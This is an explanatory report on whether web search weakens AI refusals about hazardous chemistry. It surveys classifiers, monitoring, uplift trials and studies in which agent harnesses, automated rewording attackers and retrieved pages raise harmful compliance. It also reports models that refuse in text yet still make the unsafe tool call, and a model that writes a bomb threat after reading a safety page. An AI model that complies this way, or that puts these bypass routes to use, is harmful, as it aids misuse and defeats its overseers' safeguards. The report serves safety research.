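# Does web search make AI safeguards against hazardous chemistry weaker than they appear?

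## Refusals, web search and the measure of added help

A large language model generates text in reply to written requests, including questions about chemistry. Nearly all of these questions are innocent, such as a student asking how a reaction works or a warehouse manager asking which drums to keep apart. Because a very few people want help poisoning someone, developers train their models to decline requests that look harmful. This trained behaviour, called refusal, is the most visible of the safeguards (measures against misuse).

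Early chatbots could answer only from what they had learned in training. Many models can now also search the web, open pages and use what they find in an answer. A page the model opens may contain information it would have refused to write from memory, so search might weaken the refusal. But anyone with a browser can open the same page, so refusing would have kept little from them. Whether the safeguards are weaker than they appear therefore depends both on how the models behave and on what the same person would have found with a search engine alone.

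### The path of a request

A user might ask how chlorine gas injures the lungs and how a hospital should treat someone who has inhaled it. The software passes the message to the model with a list of tools it may call, including web search. The model can then answer from what it learned in training, refuse, or write a search query.

According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, or when the user explicitly asks it to look something up. It answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts and the fundamentals of science. How chlorine damages tissue is stable knowledge, so the model would probably answer that half of the question from memory. Treatment guidance changes, so it might prompt a search. In any experiment on search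 and safety, then, a model that has a search tool may not use it, and it is likely to answer textbook chemistry questions without searching.

When Claude does search, Anthropic's servers run the query and place the results in the context window, the text the model takes into account as it writes. Fetching outside text and adding it to the context window is called retrieval. The basic version of the tool adds every result, relevant or not. In newer versions, Claude first writes and runs code to filter the results, so that only the useful parts are added. Claude can then search again. Anthropic writes that a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more. When it has finished searching, Claude writes an answer with citations. A model that can run searches, open pages and act over several steps like this is called a search agent.

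A model with web search can refuse at the outset, when it is about to write a particular query, or after it has read the pages. By that last point, its task has changed from recalling information to summarising text it has been given. This may partly explain why Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, found that search agents were more likely to produce harmful output than their base models.

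### Where the safeguards act

The earliest safeguard a developer can apply is to leave hazardous material out of the training data. Campbell, Herington and White (2023), in *Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk*, tested this on models that predict molecular properties and are far simpler than chatbots. Leaving out the sensitive data often made predictions about it unreliable enough to hinder misuse. But the developer cannot control how unreliable those predictions become, because a good model extrapolates from the data it was trained on. A search tool is a bigger problem, because the model may be able to read the omitted material on a web page just before it answers.

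Refusal training is the next safeguard, and it acts whenever the model writes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report for an agent that browses the web, states that the company trained the model to refuse every request for help with biological weaponization. The model was also trained never to give detailed, actionable assistance on dual-use biology topics, meaning those that serve both legitimate work and harm. When it refuses, it may still offer a general explanation. If the same rules were applied to chlorine, the model could describe the injury and its treatment but would have to refuse operational assistance, which is help with making, preparing or acquiring a substance.

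Classifiers are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful, so that blocking doesn't depend on the main model refusing. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), an input filter blocks almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. This claim doesn't cover indirect requests. In *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*, a paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Stewart (2024) saw the text of an OpenAI model's reply begin to appear and then vanish, apparently because a classifier was checking the output.

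OpenAI's browsing agent uses two classifiers in sequence. A fast one checks whether the content is related to biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model places the content in a taxonomy of biological threats, which determines whether the user may see it. The two classifiers scan the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools, including web searches, and the final answer. The system card presents them as a safeguard against both biological and chemical risk, but the fast classifier checks for biology, so a purely chemical question probably would not trigger it.

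That was the arrangement in July 2025. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI writes that its safeguards "cover a broad array of biological and chemical risks", but its published testing still focuses much more on biology than on chemistry. OpenAI regards biological threats as potentially more severe, so it prioritizes biological capability tests and uses them to represent the whole category. The fixed set of adversarial prompts it reports on covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. These results therefore don't show how well the model's safeguards hold up on chemistry.

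Account monitoring works over a longer period. Automated systems and human reviewers check conversations, and OpenAI bans users who try to get help with a biological threat. In extreme cases it may notify the police. In the Astra card, OpenAI reasons that a person bent on severe harm would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across many steps. It therefore worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards, and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to hinder such a person. This argument fits a long project better than a short one, because a user who lacks only one fact will show no pattern of persistent probing for a reviewer to notice.

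When a model can search the web, developers can also restrict which sites it visits, a safeguard that doesn't apply to a plain chatbot. OpenAI stops its agent from visiting certain websites associated with harmful or illicit activity, and developers who use Claude's search tool can block domains or allow only approved ones. These restrictions are probably most useful against sites that exist for illicit purposes and least useful when the worrying detail is in an ordinary scientific journal.

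Most of these layers run on the developer's servers, but anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model at home. As Stewart pointed out, a person who does this can leave the classifier off, and there is no account to monitor. The downloaded model keeps only the safeguards the developer added in training.

Developers and outside researchers often test refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusal training. OpenAI runs its own jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers that surround it in the product, and says that these tests measure only one layer of protection. A request that gets through in such a test might still be blocked in real use, and a high refusal rate doesn't show whether the classifiers work.

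### Why chemistry is hard to police

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its member states ever to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article I General Obligations*). Article II counts every toxic chemical and precursor as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, research or protection, and its type and quantity fit that purpose (Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty's own body).

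The treaty thus defines a weapon by its intended use. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the general purpose criterion, and it applies whether or not the chemical appears in the Convention's schedules, its lists of substances singled out for verification. Chlorine is in none of the schedules. Industry uses it on a very large scale worldwide, and, as OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* notes, people have also used it recently as a weapon. A list of forbidden names would not separate the two uses. An inspector can at least compare a factory's stocks with its stated business, but a model has only a few lines of text, and a paramedic, a toxicology student and a poisoner could all type the same ones.

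Dual-use chemistry is knowledge that serves medicine, industry or safety and could also serve harm. Chemists need to know which compounds are toxic to avoid making them by accident, so Campbell and colleagues argue that toxicity data should stay generally available and that the models which predict toxicity should stay accurate. They also describe a demonstration in which the researcher Fabio Urbina and his team turned their own drug-discovery model towards toxic compounds. It produced 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including known nerve agents. For safety reasons nobody tested the new ones, so their toxicity remains a prediction. A filter can't screen molecules by their parts, because a group of atoms that contributes to toxicity in one compound may be essential to a harmless one.

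The same chemical can be described in many ways. Aspirin is also acetylsalicylic acid, 2-acetoxybenzoic acid, number 50-78-2 in the standard chemical registry, and CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters. Campbell and colleagues list two other common notations of this kind, as well as numerical fingerprints and graphs. A chemical can also have trade names and different names in different languages. A classifier learns from examples that somebody first has to collect, as Stewart observed, and these tend to come from the most widely spoken languages. A model with a good grasp of chemistry may well recognize that two descriptions refer to the same substance, but its refusal training may not work equally well for both, so a refusal rate measured with one way of asking may not apply to another.

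Developers could respond by blocking more, but that would hinder legitimate users. OpenAI tuned its reasoning monitor to miss as little as possible, and on a deliberately hard set of biology examples, about 35% of what it flagged should have been let through. Researchers in Stewart's own field, who work against the spread of weapons, found that models often refused to help them analyse a text on the subject. Some developers therefore vet users as well as requests. Under the trusted-access programme described in the ChatGPT agent card, approved customers in fields such as biodefence get detailed answers to dual-use questions, while the block on weaponization stays in place.

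### Measuring added help

How much a safeguard is worth depends on what the user could have done without the model, so none of this settles the question. Early in 2024, Stewart asked whether the model has a distinct and new role or is "simply repackaging information that could be found online". He thought that a model which merely outlines a production process adds little to books and the web, and that stopping it would usually be disproportionate. He was more worried about technical assistance, where a user describes a problem and the model helps to fix it, and that models might pass on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that rarely gets into print.

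Researchers now call the quantity at issue uplift. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define it as the marginal increase in what a non-expert can plan or carry out with a model's help, relative to public tools alone. Let S stand for a user's success score on some task. Then:

> Uplift = S(search + model) − S(search)

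The last term is the search baseline, which is what the same user achieves with ordinary internet search and no language model. Even an excellent answer provides no uplift if the user would have done as well with search alone. Uplift can also be negative. Experts who tried OpenAI's browsing agent on biology judged that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

In the study by Gupta's team, most of whom were at Amazon, S is the quality of a plan on paper, since nobody could ethically let a participant carry one out. The team recruited people with a little training in the relevant science and asked them to write plans for an attack in a fictional scenario. Some had a search engine, and others had a model that Amazon had not yet released. Experts then scored every stage of the plans for things like accuracy, completeness and the chance of success, without knowing which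 plans came from which group. The chemistry results did not meet the team's criteria for material uplift, which were set in advance. The difference had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of comparisons, and it had to be at least a tenth of the scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan with the model from the start and when they used the model to improve a plan they already had.

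The worth of the safeguards is a difference between two uplifts, that of an unrestricted model (the same model without its safeguards) and that of the safeguarded one:

> Effect of safeguards = [S(search + unrestricted model) − S(search)] − [S(search + safeguarded model) − S(search)]

S(search) appears twice and cancels, which leaves S(search + unrestricted model) − S(search + safeguarded model). Researchers could therefore measure the safeguards' effect in points without testing a group that had only a search engine. They would need that group to calculate what share of the uplift the safeguards remove, because this means dividing the effect by the unrestricted model's uplift over search alone.

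Developers keep unrestricted models for testing. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. This design measures the uplift from the unrestricted model, but measuring the effect of the safeguards would require a third group using the public version of Claude.

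Counting refusals is a poor substitute for the missing measurement of added help. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge in biology. It would have scored 90% if OpenAI had counted every refusal and every deliberately vague answer as correct. The model's real ability lies between those figures, and neither measures how well a person would complete a task with the model's help.

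A model's refusal rate can differ greatly from the share of uplift its safeguards remove. Suppose, for illustration, that users score 10 out of 100 with search alone, 30 with search and an unrestricted model, and 25 with search and the safeguarded version. The unrestricted model's uplift is 20 points and the safeguarded model's is 15, so the safeguards remove a quarter of the uplift. The same scores could result if the safeguarded model refused nine requests in ten but users got what they needed from the tenth answer and looked up the rest, or if it refused only one in ten and the missing answer lowered their scores.

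Suppose the three scores are 10, 11 and 11. Both versions of the model have an uplift of 1 point, so the safeguards remove none of it. A test that counted refusals might make this model look alarming, but even flawless safeguards would only have brought the users down from 11 to 10. The share of uplift removed is also unreliable when the scores are this close. An error of one point in the last score would be enough to change it from none to all, and a trial with a few dozen people could easily be off by that much.

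A model that can search the web raises two separate questions. The first is how often its refusals fail when it has a search tool and the user can word requests freely. The second is whether those failures give the user any more help than a search engine would have.

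## Three views of what the safeguards are worth

Researchers, developers and arms-control specialists disagree about what these safeguards are worth, and most of what they have written supports one of three views. The fragility view is that refusals are weaker than they look, because testers put direct questions to a model without search tools, while real users have those tools and can reword their questions. The public-information view is that a failed refusal does little harm, because the information is already on the web and the real obstacles are materials, equipment and skill. The guidance view is that a model can select, adapt and correct information in ways that a search engine can't, so safeguards should withhold that kind of help but not facts. Much of this literature concerns biology, and its arguments don't always apply to chemistry.

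### The fragility view

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) points out that a chemist working with an AI agent is using both a language model and a harness, the layer of prompts and software that gives the model instructions, tools and repeated turns. The harness doesn't change the model's parameters, but it changes what the model reads and how many steps it takes, and earlier research had shown that changes like these can affect whether a model refuses a request. When a harness makes a model better at chemistry, developers already measure the ability of the whole agent. Lee and colleagues want them to test the whole agent's safety too, and to repeat those tests whenever the model, the tools or the instructions change.

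To see how much a harness matters, they gave 50 chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first alone and then inside five science agents. Each request asked for a change that would make a compound more harmful. When they made each request directly three times, GPT-5.2 gave at least one harmful answer to 2% of the requests alone, 24% inside an agent called Biomni, and 72% inside one called DrugAgent. They also used an automated attacker that reworded its request after each reply. It succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 2% of requests when the model was alone and on 38% to 60% inside an agent.

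The effect varied considerably. With direct requests, none of the five agents raised the rate for GPT-6-Luna, and two lowered it slightly. Lee's team used a language model to judge the answers, and no chemist checked whether they were correct, so the figures are a better measure of a model's willingness to help than of the value of the help.

A harness can add web search, which could weaken safeguards in two ways. A page might lead the model to release knowledge it would normally withhold, or it might supply knowledge that developers had kept out of the training data. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that models refused less often as they gained access to Wikipedia and the open web. They suggest that the mere presence of retrieved text changes how a model behaves.

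In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) attribute the increase in compliance to the relevance of the retrieved pages. In their experiments, pages on the same subject as a harmful request made most models more compliant, even when the pages warned against the act, although the effect was much smaller on most closed commercial models. The harmful details were often missing from the page, so the model probably supplied them from memory. If that is right, blocking dangerous pages won't solve the problem, because a useful search tool has to return relevant pages.

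The other route matters most for developers who filter their training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a set of open-weight models trained on data with dangerous biology filtered out. Some versions also had circuit breaking, a later training step meant to interrupt harmful output. The paper credits the combination with better resistance to in-context attacks, in which the user puts the dangerous material into the prompt. This suggests that filtering alone left the models more exposed to material they read while answering, such as web pages.

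A model that refuses a request in words may still carry it out. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a study of five models with 2,304 prompts, models sometimes declined an unsafe request in text but made the tool call anyway. In some cases, they did this for as many as 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal that accompanies a refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in most of the models, so its weakness can't be the whole explanation. The researchers concluded that judging an agent with tools by its chat refusals alone overestimates its safety.

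In *ChemGuard-MS*, the broadest survey for chemistry, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models about 100 compounds that appear in official and scientific records of drugs, toxic chemicals and other regulated substances. They asked each model to identify a compound in one conversation and to help make, prepare or acquire it in another. The models gave substantive operational assistance 74.8% of the time and explicitly refused 22.1% of the time. They assisted 73.2% of the time when they had mentioned the compound's regulatory status in the first conversation and 77.8% when they had not. This difference is small enough to be chance, so being able to say that a substance is regulated apparently did little to make a model hold back.

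Medicines and new psychoactive substances make up 88.5% of the collection that Shao's team assembled, and the team counted partial help as assistance, so the three-quarters figure is not the rate at which these models would help with a chemical weapon. Results also differed widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash assisted in 10% of cases and Kimi K2.6 in 96%. The audit did not test search or rewording, because each conversation was a single direct question. It suggests that some models rarely refuse such requests even when asked directly, which leaves little refusal for search to weaken.

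Developers have started to test models in the settings that worry these researchers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when it handles harmful requests as an agent. The examples are planning a violent attack and committing fraud, so the finding is only indirect evidence about chemistry.

### The public-information view

People made this argument about biology first. In January 2024, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly raise the risk of a bioweapon, because they offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet. That December, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and reached much the same conclusion. Several of them worked for AI developers, including Cohere and Mistral.

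Their argument has two independent parts. The first is that no one had shown that models help people more than the internet does. An early exercise with students had raised concern, but it had no comparison group with ordinary internet access. Three later exercises included such a group. Two found no statistically significant uplift, and in the third, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without giving the full statistics.

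The other part is that an attacker needs more than information. They have to turn an intention into an idea, the idea into biological data such as a genome, and the data into a living agent, then grow, test and release it. Reading helps mainly with the early steps. The later ones take a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and Peppin's team cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. Even if a model answered every question perfectly, the likelihood of an attack might still be low.

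Peppin and colleagues called the research nascent and often speculative, and they knew of no study that had examined how better information affects the later steps. Their conclusion covered the models available in 2024, and they did not rule out that later models would be more dangerous. Anyone repeating it in 2026 needs newer evidence for the claim about information. The claim about materials and skill has held up better because it depends less on how capable the models are.

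Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University researcher who studies biological weapons programmes, uses their history to make a more durable version of this argument in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Soviet scientists at an institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not produce the weapon from the documents. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them, and then spent three more years adapting the process to the plant. The work took five years in all, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

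Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the delay to tacit knowledge, which she thinks most analysts understand too narrowly, as laboratory tips that somebody could write down. Some of it is like that, but some belongs to individuals who don't know they have it and pass it on only by working next to others for a long time. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. On this account, a model's step-by-step instructions are just more written information. A novice can't tell which steps are wrong, and even flawless instructions don't provide manual skill or the judgement to adjust for different water, equipment or reagents.

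She therefore wants governments to concentrate on keeping weapons programmes from acquiring expertise and from fitting their parts together. Export controls help, because a covert programme has to buy from many sources and its purchases may not work together. She does not regard AI as benign, but she wants any regulation to be based on observing what scientists can do with it.

Others make the same point. OODA Loop's *Biological Smoke Detectors* compares a would-be attacker to someone who has read how to perform a liver transplant but has never operated. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert quoted in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, said the major problem for experienced actors is turning a virus into a weapon, not necessarily making it.

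Only part of this applies to chemistry. Biological agents are easily contaminated and sensitive to handling, which is one reason the American and Soviet programmes struggled. Chemicals do not have to be kept alive, and a person who misuses an industrial chemical such as chlorine does not have to make anything. Obtaining a dangerous substance, surviving the handling of it and spreading it are still practical problems, but they differ from those at Stepnogorsk.

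Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute the argument from tacit knowledge. They think that safety assessments which rely on it create a false sense of security. Their subject is biology, but one of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. He shows that a determined person can sometimes do without years in a laboratory, which weakens the claim that skill is a reliable barrier. He did this before chatbots existed, so a model's refusal would have made no difference to him, and his case also supports the claim that public information can be enough.

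The material obstacles could shrink as well. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of the organisation's scientific advisers, describes cloud laboratories, where customers send digital instructions and machines at the provider's site carry out the experiment. RAND researchers had identified 15 organisations that run them. The working group notes that a customer who combined such a service with AI tools for planning syntheses could in principle design and make a complex molecule without touching the ingredients or the equipment. Monitoring who buys chemicals and glassware would then reveal only part of the activity.

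This is mostly a concern about the future. Automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research, and providers can check customers' identities, screen orders and keep logs. If these laboratories become more widely used, the obstacle to an attacker would depend on how carefully a few companies vet their customers, which is less reassuring than the attacker having to build a laboratory.

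### The guidance view

People who hold this view agree that facts are easy to find and skill is scarce. They conclude that developers should worry most about a model that can make up for missing skill. Stewart, who worried more about technical assistance than about general outlines, gives the example of someone machining a metal part who asks why its finish is flawed. A search engine can find pages about flawed finishes, but the user must work out which one applies. With a model, the user can describe the machine and the metal, get a suggested cause, and get another suggestion if the first remedy fails.

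The law makes a similar distinction. Stewart notes that technical assistance with weapons and dual-use technology is subject to export controls, so a company whose model gives such assistance to foreign nationals could breach them. He expected models later to write code that simulates parts of a production process, and perhaps one day to design components and send them off for manufacture. At each step the model does more of the work and the user needs to know less. The OPCW's working group describes the same trend in chemistry, where software is increasingly taking over route planning, the choice of conditions and repeated optimization from human chemists.

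OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (June 2026) presents evidence that a model can contribute to laboratory chemistry as well as look it up. The paper concerns Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that forms carbon–nitrogen bonds and is useful for making medicines. The reaction had historically given low yields with one important family of starting materials, meaning that little of the material turned into the desired product.

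OpenAI connected its GPT-5.4 model to Maria, an AI system made by Molecule.one and linked to an automated laboratory, and gave it the open-ended goal of improving one of several important classes of reaction. GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of research proposals. Human chemists read the few that ranked highest and chose four to test. For one of these, the model had identified the troublesome family of starting materials by itself and suggested a type of additive that surprised the chemists. Maria turned the plan into detailed instructions, ran the reactions and returned the results. The system then designed a second round of experiments to test ideas from the first, and found that a much cheaper relative of the additive worked nearly as well.

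Over the two rounds, Maria ran 10,080 reactions. Under the best conditions, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions with a yield above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Chemists then repeated the comparison by hand, at ordinary laboratory scale, for 14 pairs of starting materials. Yields rose for 11 pairs and more than doubled for eight. A search engine could have found papers about the reaction, but not proposed the additive, interpreted the first results or planned the next experiments.

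It is harder to say how much the model alone would help a user. People wrote the prompts that steered and graded the proposals, chose which ones to test, corrected some of the experimental plans and helped to run the laboratory. One of the other three proposals turned out to be wrong. OpenAI did not report how a team of chemists with the same laboratory and an ordinary search engine would have done, so the result does not measure uplift. The project also had plenty of the specialised equipment and expert judgement that an attacker would lack, according to the public-information view.

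OpenAI warns against reading the result as evidence that the system can help with harmful applications. The work involved no toxins or chemical weapons, and nobody tested whether the result would transfer to them. The result does support the premise that a model can adapt a procedure and learn from failed attempts, which the guidance view depends on. It doesn't show whether the model could do the same for an untrained person with poor equipment.

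Shao and colleagues have built software that puts this view into practice. It sorts each request by what the user wants to do: learn about a compound, protect people from it, make or change it, or acquire it. Separately, it checks the compound against official registries and compares its structure with those of known substances. The software allows requests for description or protection however dangerous the compound is, but blocks requests to make or acquire a flagged compound. Under such rules, a question about treating chlorine injuries should pass even though it names chlorine.

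In the team's own benchmark, the system blocked 93.9% of operational requests about risky compounds and held the rest for human review. It let through 98.3% of requests for description or protection, and most of its mistakes on these involved paperwork, such as how to fill in an approval form for acquiring a sample. It blocked or held a larger share, 25.1%, of chemists' operational requests about compounds in the comparison group. The team had looked at the wording of the test requests while developing the system, so it may perform worse on requests that people phrase in their own way. The system also controls whether connected laboratory tools may run, which is easier to restrict than what a chatbot writes.

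People who want selective refusals draw the line in different places. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a set of chemistry tests for language models, considers a model misaligned if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. It says models should refuse requests about controlled or hazardous molecules and help with harmless ones. That standard depends on the substance, while Shao's team also considers the action.

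Web search makes it harder to separate sharing facts from giving guidance. A model that reads ten public pages, picks the most reliable one and adapts it to the user's circumstances has revealed no secrets, but it has given guidance. A rule that allows facts but not guidance would have to specify how to treat such an answer.

### Where the developers stand

The large developers' statements draw on more than one of these views. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. Anthropic also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model falls below the next level, CB-2, at which a model can do the work of experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons.

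Anthropic's judgement varies with the model. It found the earlier Mythos 5 much harder to classify than its predecessors, and thought that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic thinks the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 offers limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it is again uncertain. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of the Mythos 5.1 decision, recommends that Anthropic develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, carry out more evaluations with people, and commission independent risk assessments.

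OpenAI takes a precautionary approach. It treated its browsing agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, which triggers stricter safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent had crossed the threshold. In the *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI gave the reasoning model in that family the same classification on the same grounds. It describes the threshold there as whether a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, so here too biology stands in for chemistry. For Astra, OpenAI says it improved the safe handling of dangerous requests and reduced needless refusals of harmless ones, an aim that fits the guidance view.

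When reporters ask about specific chatbot answers, the companies sound more like Peppin and colleagues. Scientists told The New York Times in 2026 that chatbots had given them advice on biological weapons. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said the outputs reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. They also acknowledged continuing risks and said they were strengthening their safeguards.

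This doesn't flatly contradict Anthropic's system cards, because a given answer may contain only public facts even if the model, without safeguards, could take a person through a whole project. But the reply to the newspaper is based on what information is available, and the CB-1 judgement on what a person could do with the model's help, so they give very different impressions of what a refusal is worth.

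### Where the views conflict

The fragility view and the public-information view can both be true. A model with search might answer every request it should refuse, yet never tell users anything they wouldn't have found as quickly in a browser. In that case, Lee's team would be right about the refusals and Peppin's team about the risk. Someone who accepted both views would probably leave the refusals as they are and focus on controlling materials and vetting the customers of cloud laboratories.

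The fragility view is just as compatible with the guidance view. If both are true, the situation is more worrying, because refusals often fail and the answers that get through are useful. The sensible response would be to strengthen the safeguards around troubleshooting and adaptation, and to relax them around textbook facts, where they mostly frustrate students.

The public-information view and the guidance view disagree most sharply, though both accept that facts are easy to find and skill is scarce. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that advice from a model cannot replace practice, whereas Anthropic's CB-1 judgement implies that it can make up for some missing training. Both could be right, but about different people. A novice may be unable to use the advice or notice its mistakes, while someone with a little laboratory experience may need help with only a few problems. If so, the danger depends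 on how many people models add to the small group who could carry out an attack, and an average over all users would hide that increase.

The views therefore differ on four points of fact or judgement. The first is whether search itself makes models refuse less, or whether other parts of an agent cause the failures that researchers have found. The second is how much refusals depend on wording, and the third is how much the other safeguards catch when a refusal fails. The fourth is how much uplift a model gives over the right baseline. Trials can measure uplift for a particular group of people, but somebody still has to judge which people matter and whether an ordinary search engine is the fair comparison.

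## Whether access to web search makes a model refuse less

*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, April 2023) describes an agent that used GPT-4, released weeks earlier, to plan and run chemistry experiments. The agent had access to Google search, a code interpreter and the manuals of laboratory robots. In a small safety test, the researchers asked it to make controlled drugs and known chemical weapons. It refused seven of the 11 requests. For the other four, it wrote a synthesis plan and began to look up how to carry it out. Nobody carried out the plans, so the test measured the agent's willingness and not its competence.

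The model refused two of the requests immediately because it recognised the names "heroin" and "mustard gas". The other five refusals came only after the agent had searched the web and read about the substance. Search therefore helped it notice dangers it had missed at first, although this recognition depended on names. The test had no version without search, so it can't show whether GPT-4 alone would have pursued more or fewer of the requests.

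### Adding Wikipedia and then the web

Yu and colleagues made that comparison in 2025 with four small open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each model answered the same requests on its own, with a tool that searched Wikipedia, and with two tools that searched the open web. Two of the test sets dealt with harmful requests, though neither was designed to test chemistry. One had short questions on subjects such as violence and fraud, and the other had 250 tasks for a web agent, such as spreading misinformation or harassing someone.

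On the short questions, the five models refused an average of 97% of requests without retrieval and 80% with Wikipedia. With the open web, they refused 78% or 83%, depending on the tool. On the agent tasks, the average refusal rate fell from 84% to 63% with Wikipedia and to about 60% with the web. Nearly all of the drop on both tests came with Wikipedia access, although Yu's team describes a consistent decline as access broadens.

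More detailed tests of one of the models, Llama 3.2 3B, fit that pattern. Fetching a single Wikipedia page noticeably lowered its refusals, and letting it search four times and read up to ten pages each time lowered them only a little more. When the researchers improved the queries so that the tool found about 50% of the right documents instead of 17%, the model's answers changed little and, if anything, became slightly safer.

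When a model stopped refusing, its answer wasn't always harmful. Yu's team also scored the answers' safety on a five-point scale, where 5 is harmless. With Wikipedia, the average fell from 4.9 to 4.5 on the short questions and from 4.5 to 4.0 on the agent tasks. According to the paper's summary, agents with search often behave more unsafely than "uncensored" models, which are copies with the refusal behaviour removed. Some agents did refuse less often than those copies on the bias tests. But on both tests of harmful requests, the four models that had such copies refused more often with any of these three tools than their copies did without one. In a separate experiment, however, Llama refused less often than its copy on both tests when it had a Wikipedia tool that matched pages by meaning instead of keywords.

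When the researchers repeated the Wikipedia test on four sizes of Google's Gemma model, the larger models kept more of their refusals. On the short questions, refusals fell from 99% to 68% for the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, but only from 100% to 94% for the largest, with 27 billion. Refusals fell further on the agent tasks, from 82% to 24% for the smallest and from 91% to 70% for the largest. Even a model that is nearly unaffected on one kind of request can therefore lose a sizable share of its refusals on another.

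The effect of search itself is hard to isolate in these experiments, because a model that gains a search tool also gets instructions to search, fetch and summarise. Yu's team suspects that these instructions push the model towards completing the task. Telling the agents to consider safety before each search and each answer restored some of the lost refusals, but usually not all.

*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) looks for the cause inside the model. Researchers can subtract a model's average internal state on harmless requests from its average state on harmful ones to get a direction associated with refusing. They can then measure how far a new request moves the model along that direction, and how this changes as they vary parts of the agent's context. As the title suggests, one possible cause is the tool descriptions, which are in the context whether or not the model searches.

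### Holding the page constant

Nawal and colleagues removed many of these differences by choosing the pages themselves. They took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used test set, and collected 1,405 real web pages on the same subjects. An AI model rated each page for relevance and stance, from opposing the act to supplying exactly what was requested. The collection, HarmURLBench, has up to five pages for each request, one at each level of stance. The team shares it only with researchers who identify themselves, because an open list could help people find harmful material.

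They then tested eight open-weight models from five families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In some runs, the model received only the request. In others, the prompt also included the text of a web page. In a third set, the model acted as an agent and opened the page with a tool before answering. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

The eight models' average score was 1.80 when they were given only the request. Adding the text of a page to the prompt raised it to 2.47, and having the model open the page itself raised it to 2.66. The share of answers that scored 3 or more, which the team counts as harmful, rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% when the model opened the page itself. The page's text accounted for more than three quarters of the rise in the average, and using a tool accounted for the rest.

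The score depended on the subject of the page. When the researchers kept the request, the tool and the instructions the same but used pages on unrelated subjects, the average fell to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. If the agent's instructions or its tool had been enough to weaken refusals, these runs should have scored higher.

The agents' instructions to answer from the page are probably not the main reason for that fall. A model following them with an irrelevant page might just report that it found nothing useful. But in another experiment, six of the models first read an encyclopaedia article about bicycles and then received the harmful request with no mention of the article, and they averaged 1.74.

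### Why a warning can weaken a refusal

Even pages that warned against the act raised the average score, a result Nawal's team calls the Safe Source Paradox. The eight models averaged 1.80 with no page, 2.25 with the pages most opposed to the request, and 2.91 with the pages that supplied the most help. The most opposed pages raised the score for seven of the eight models, but the rise was statistically reliable for only five.

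In one example, Qwen 2.5 14B refused to write a bomb threat when it received the request alone. It then read a fire-safety page on how to evacuate a building and record the details of a threatening call. The page contained no threat to copy, but the model wrote a complete one and added a note that such threats are illegal.

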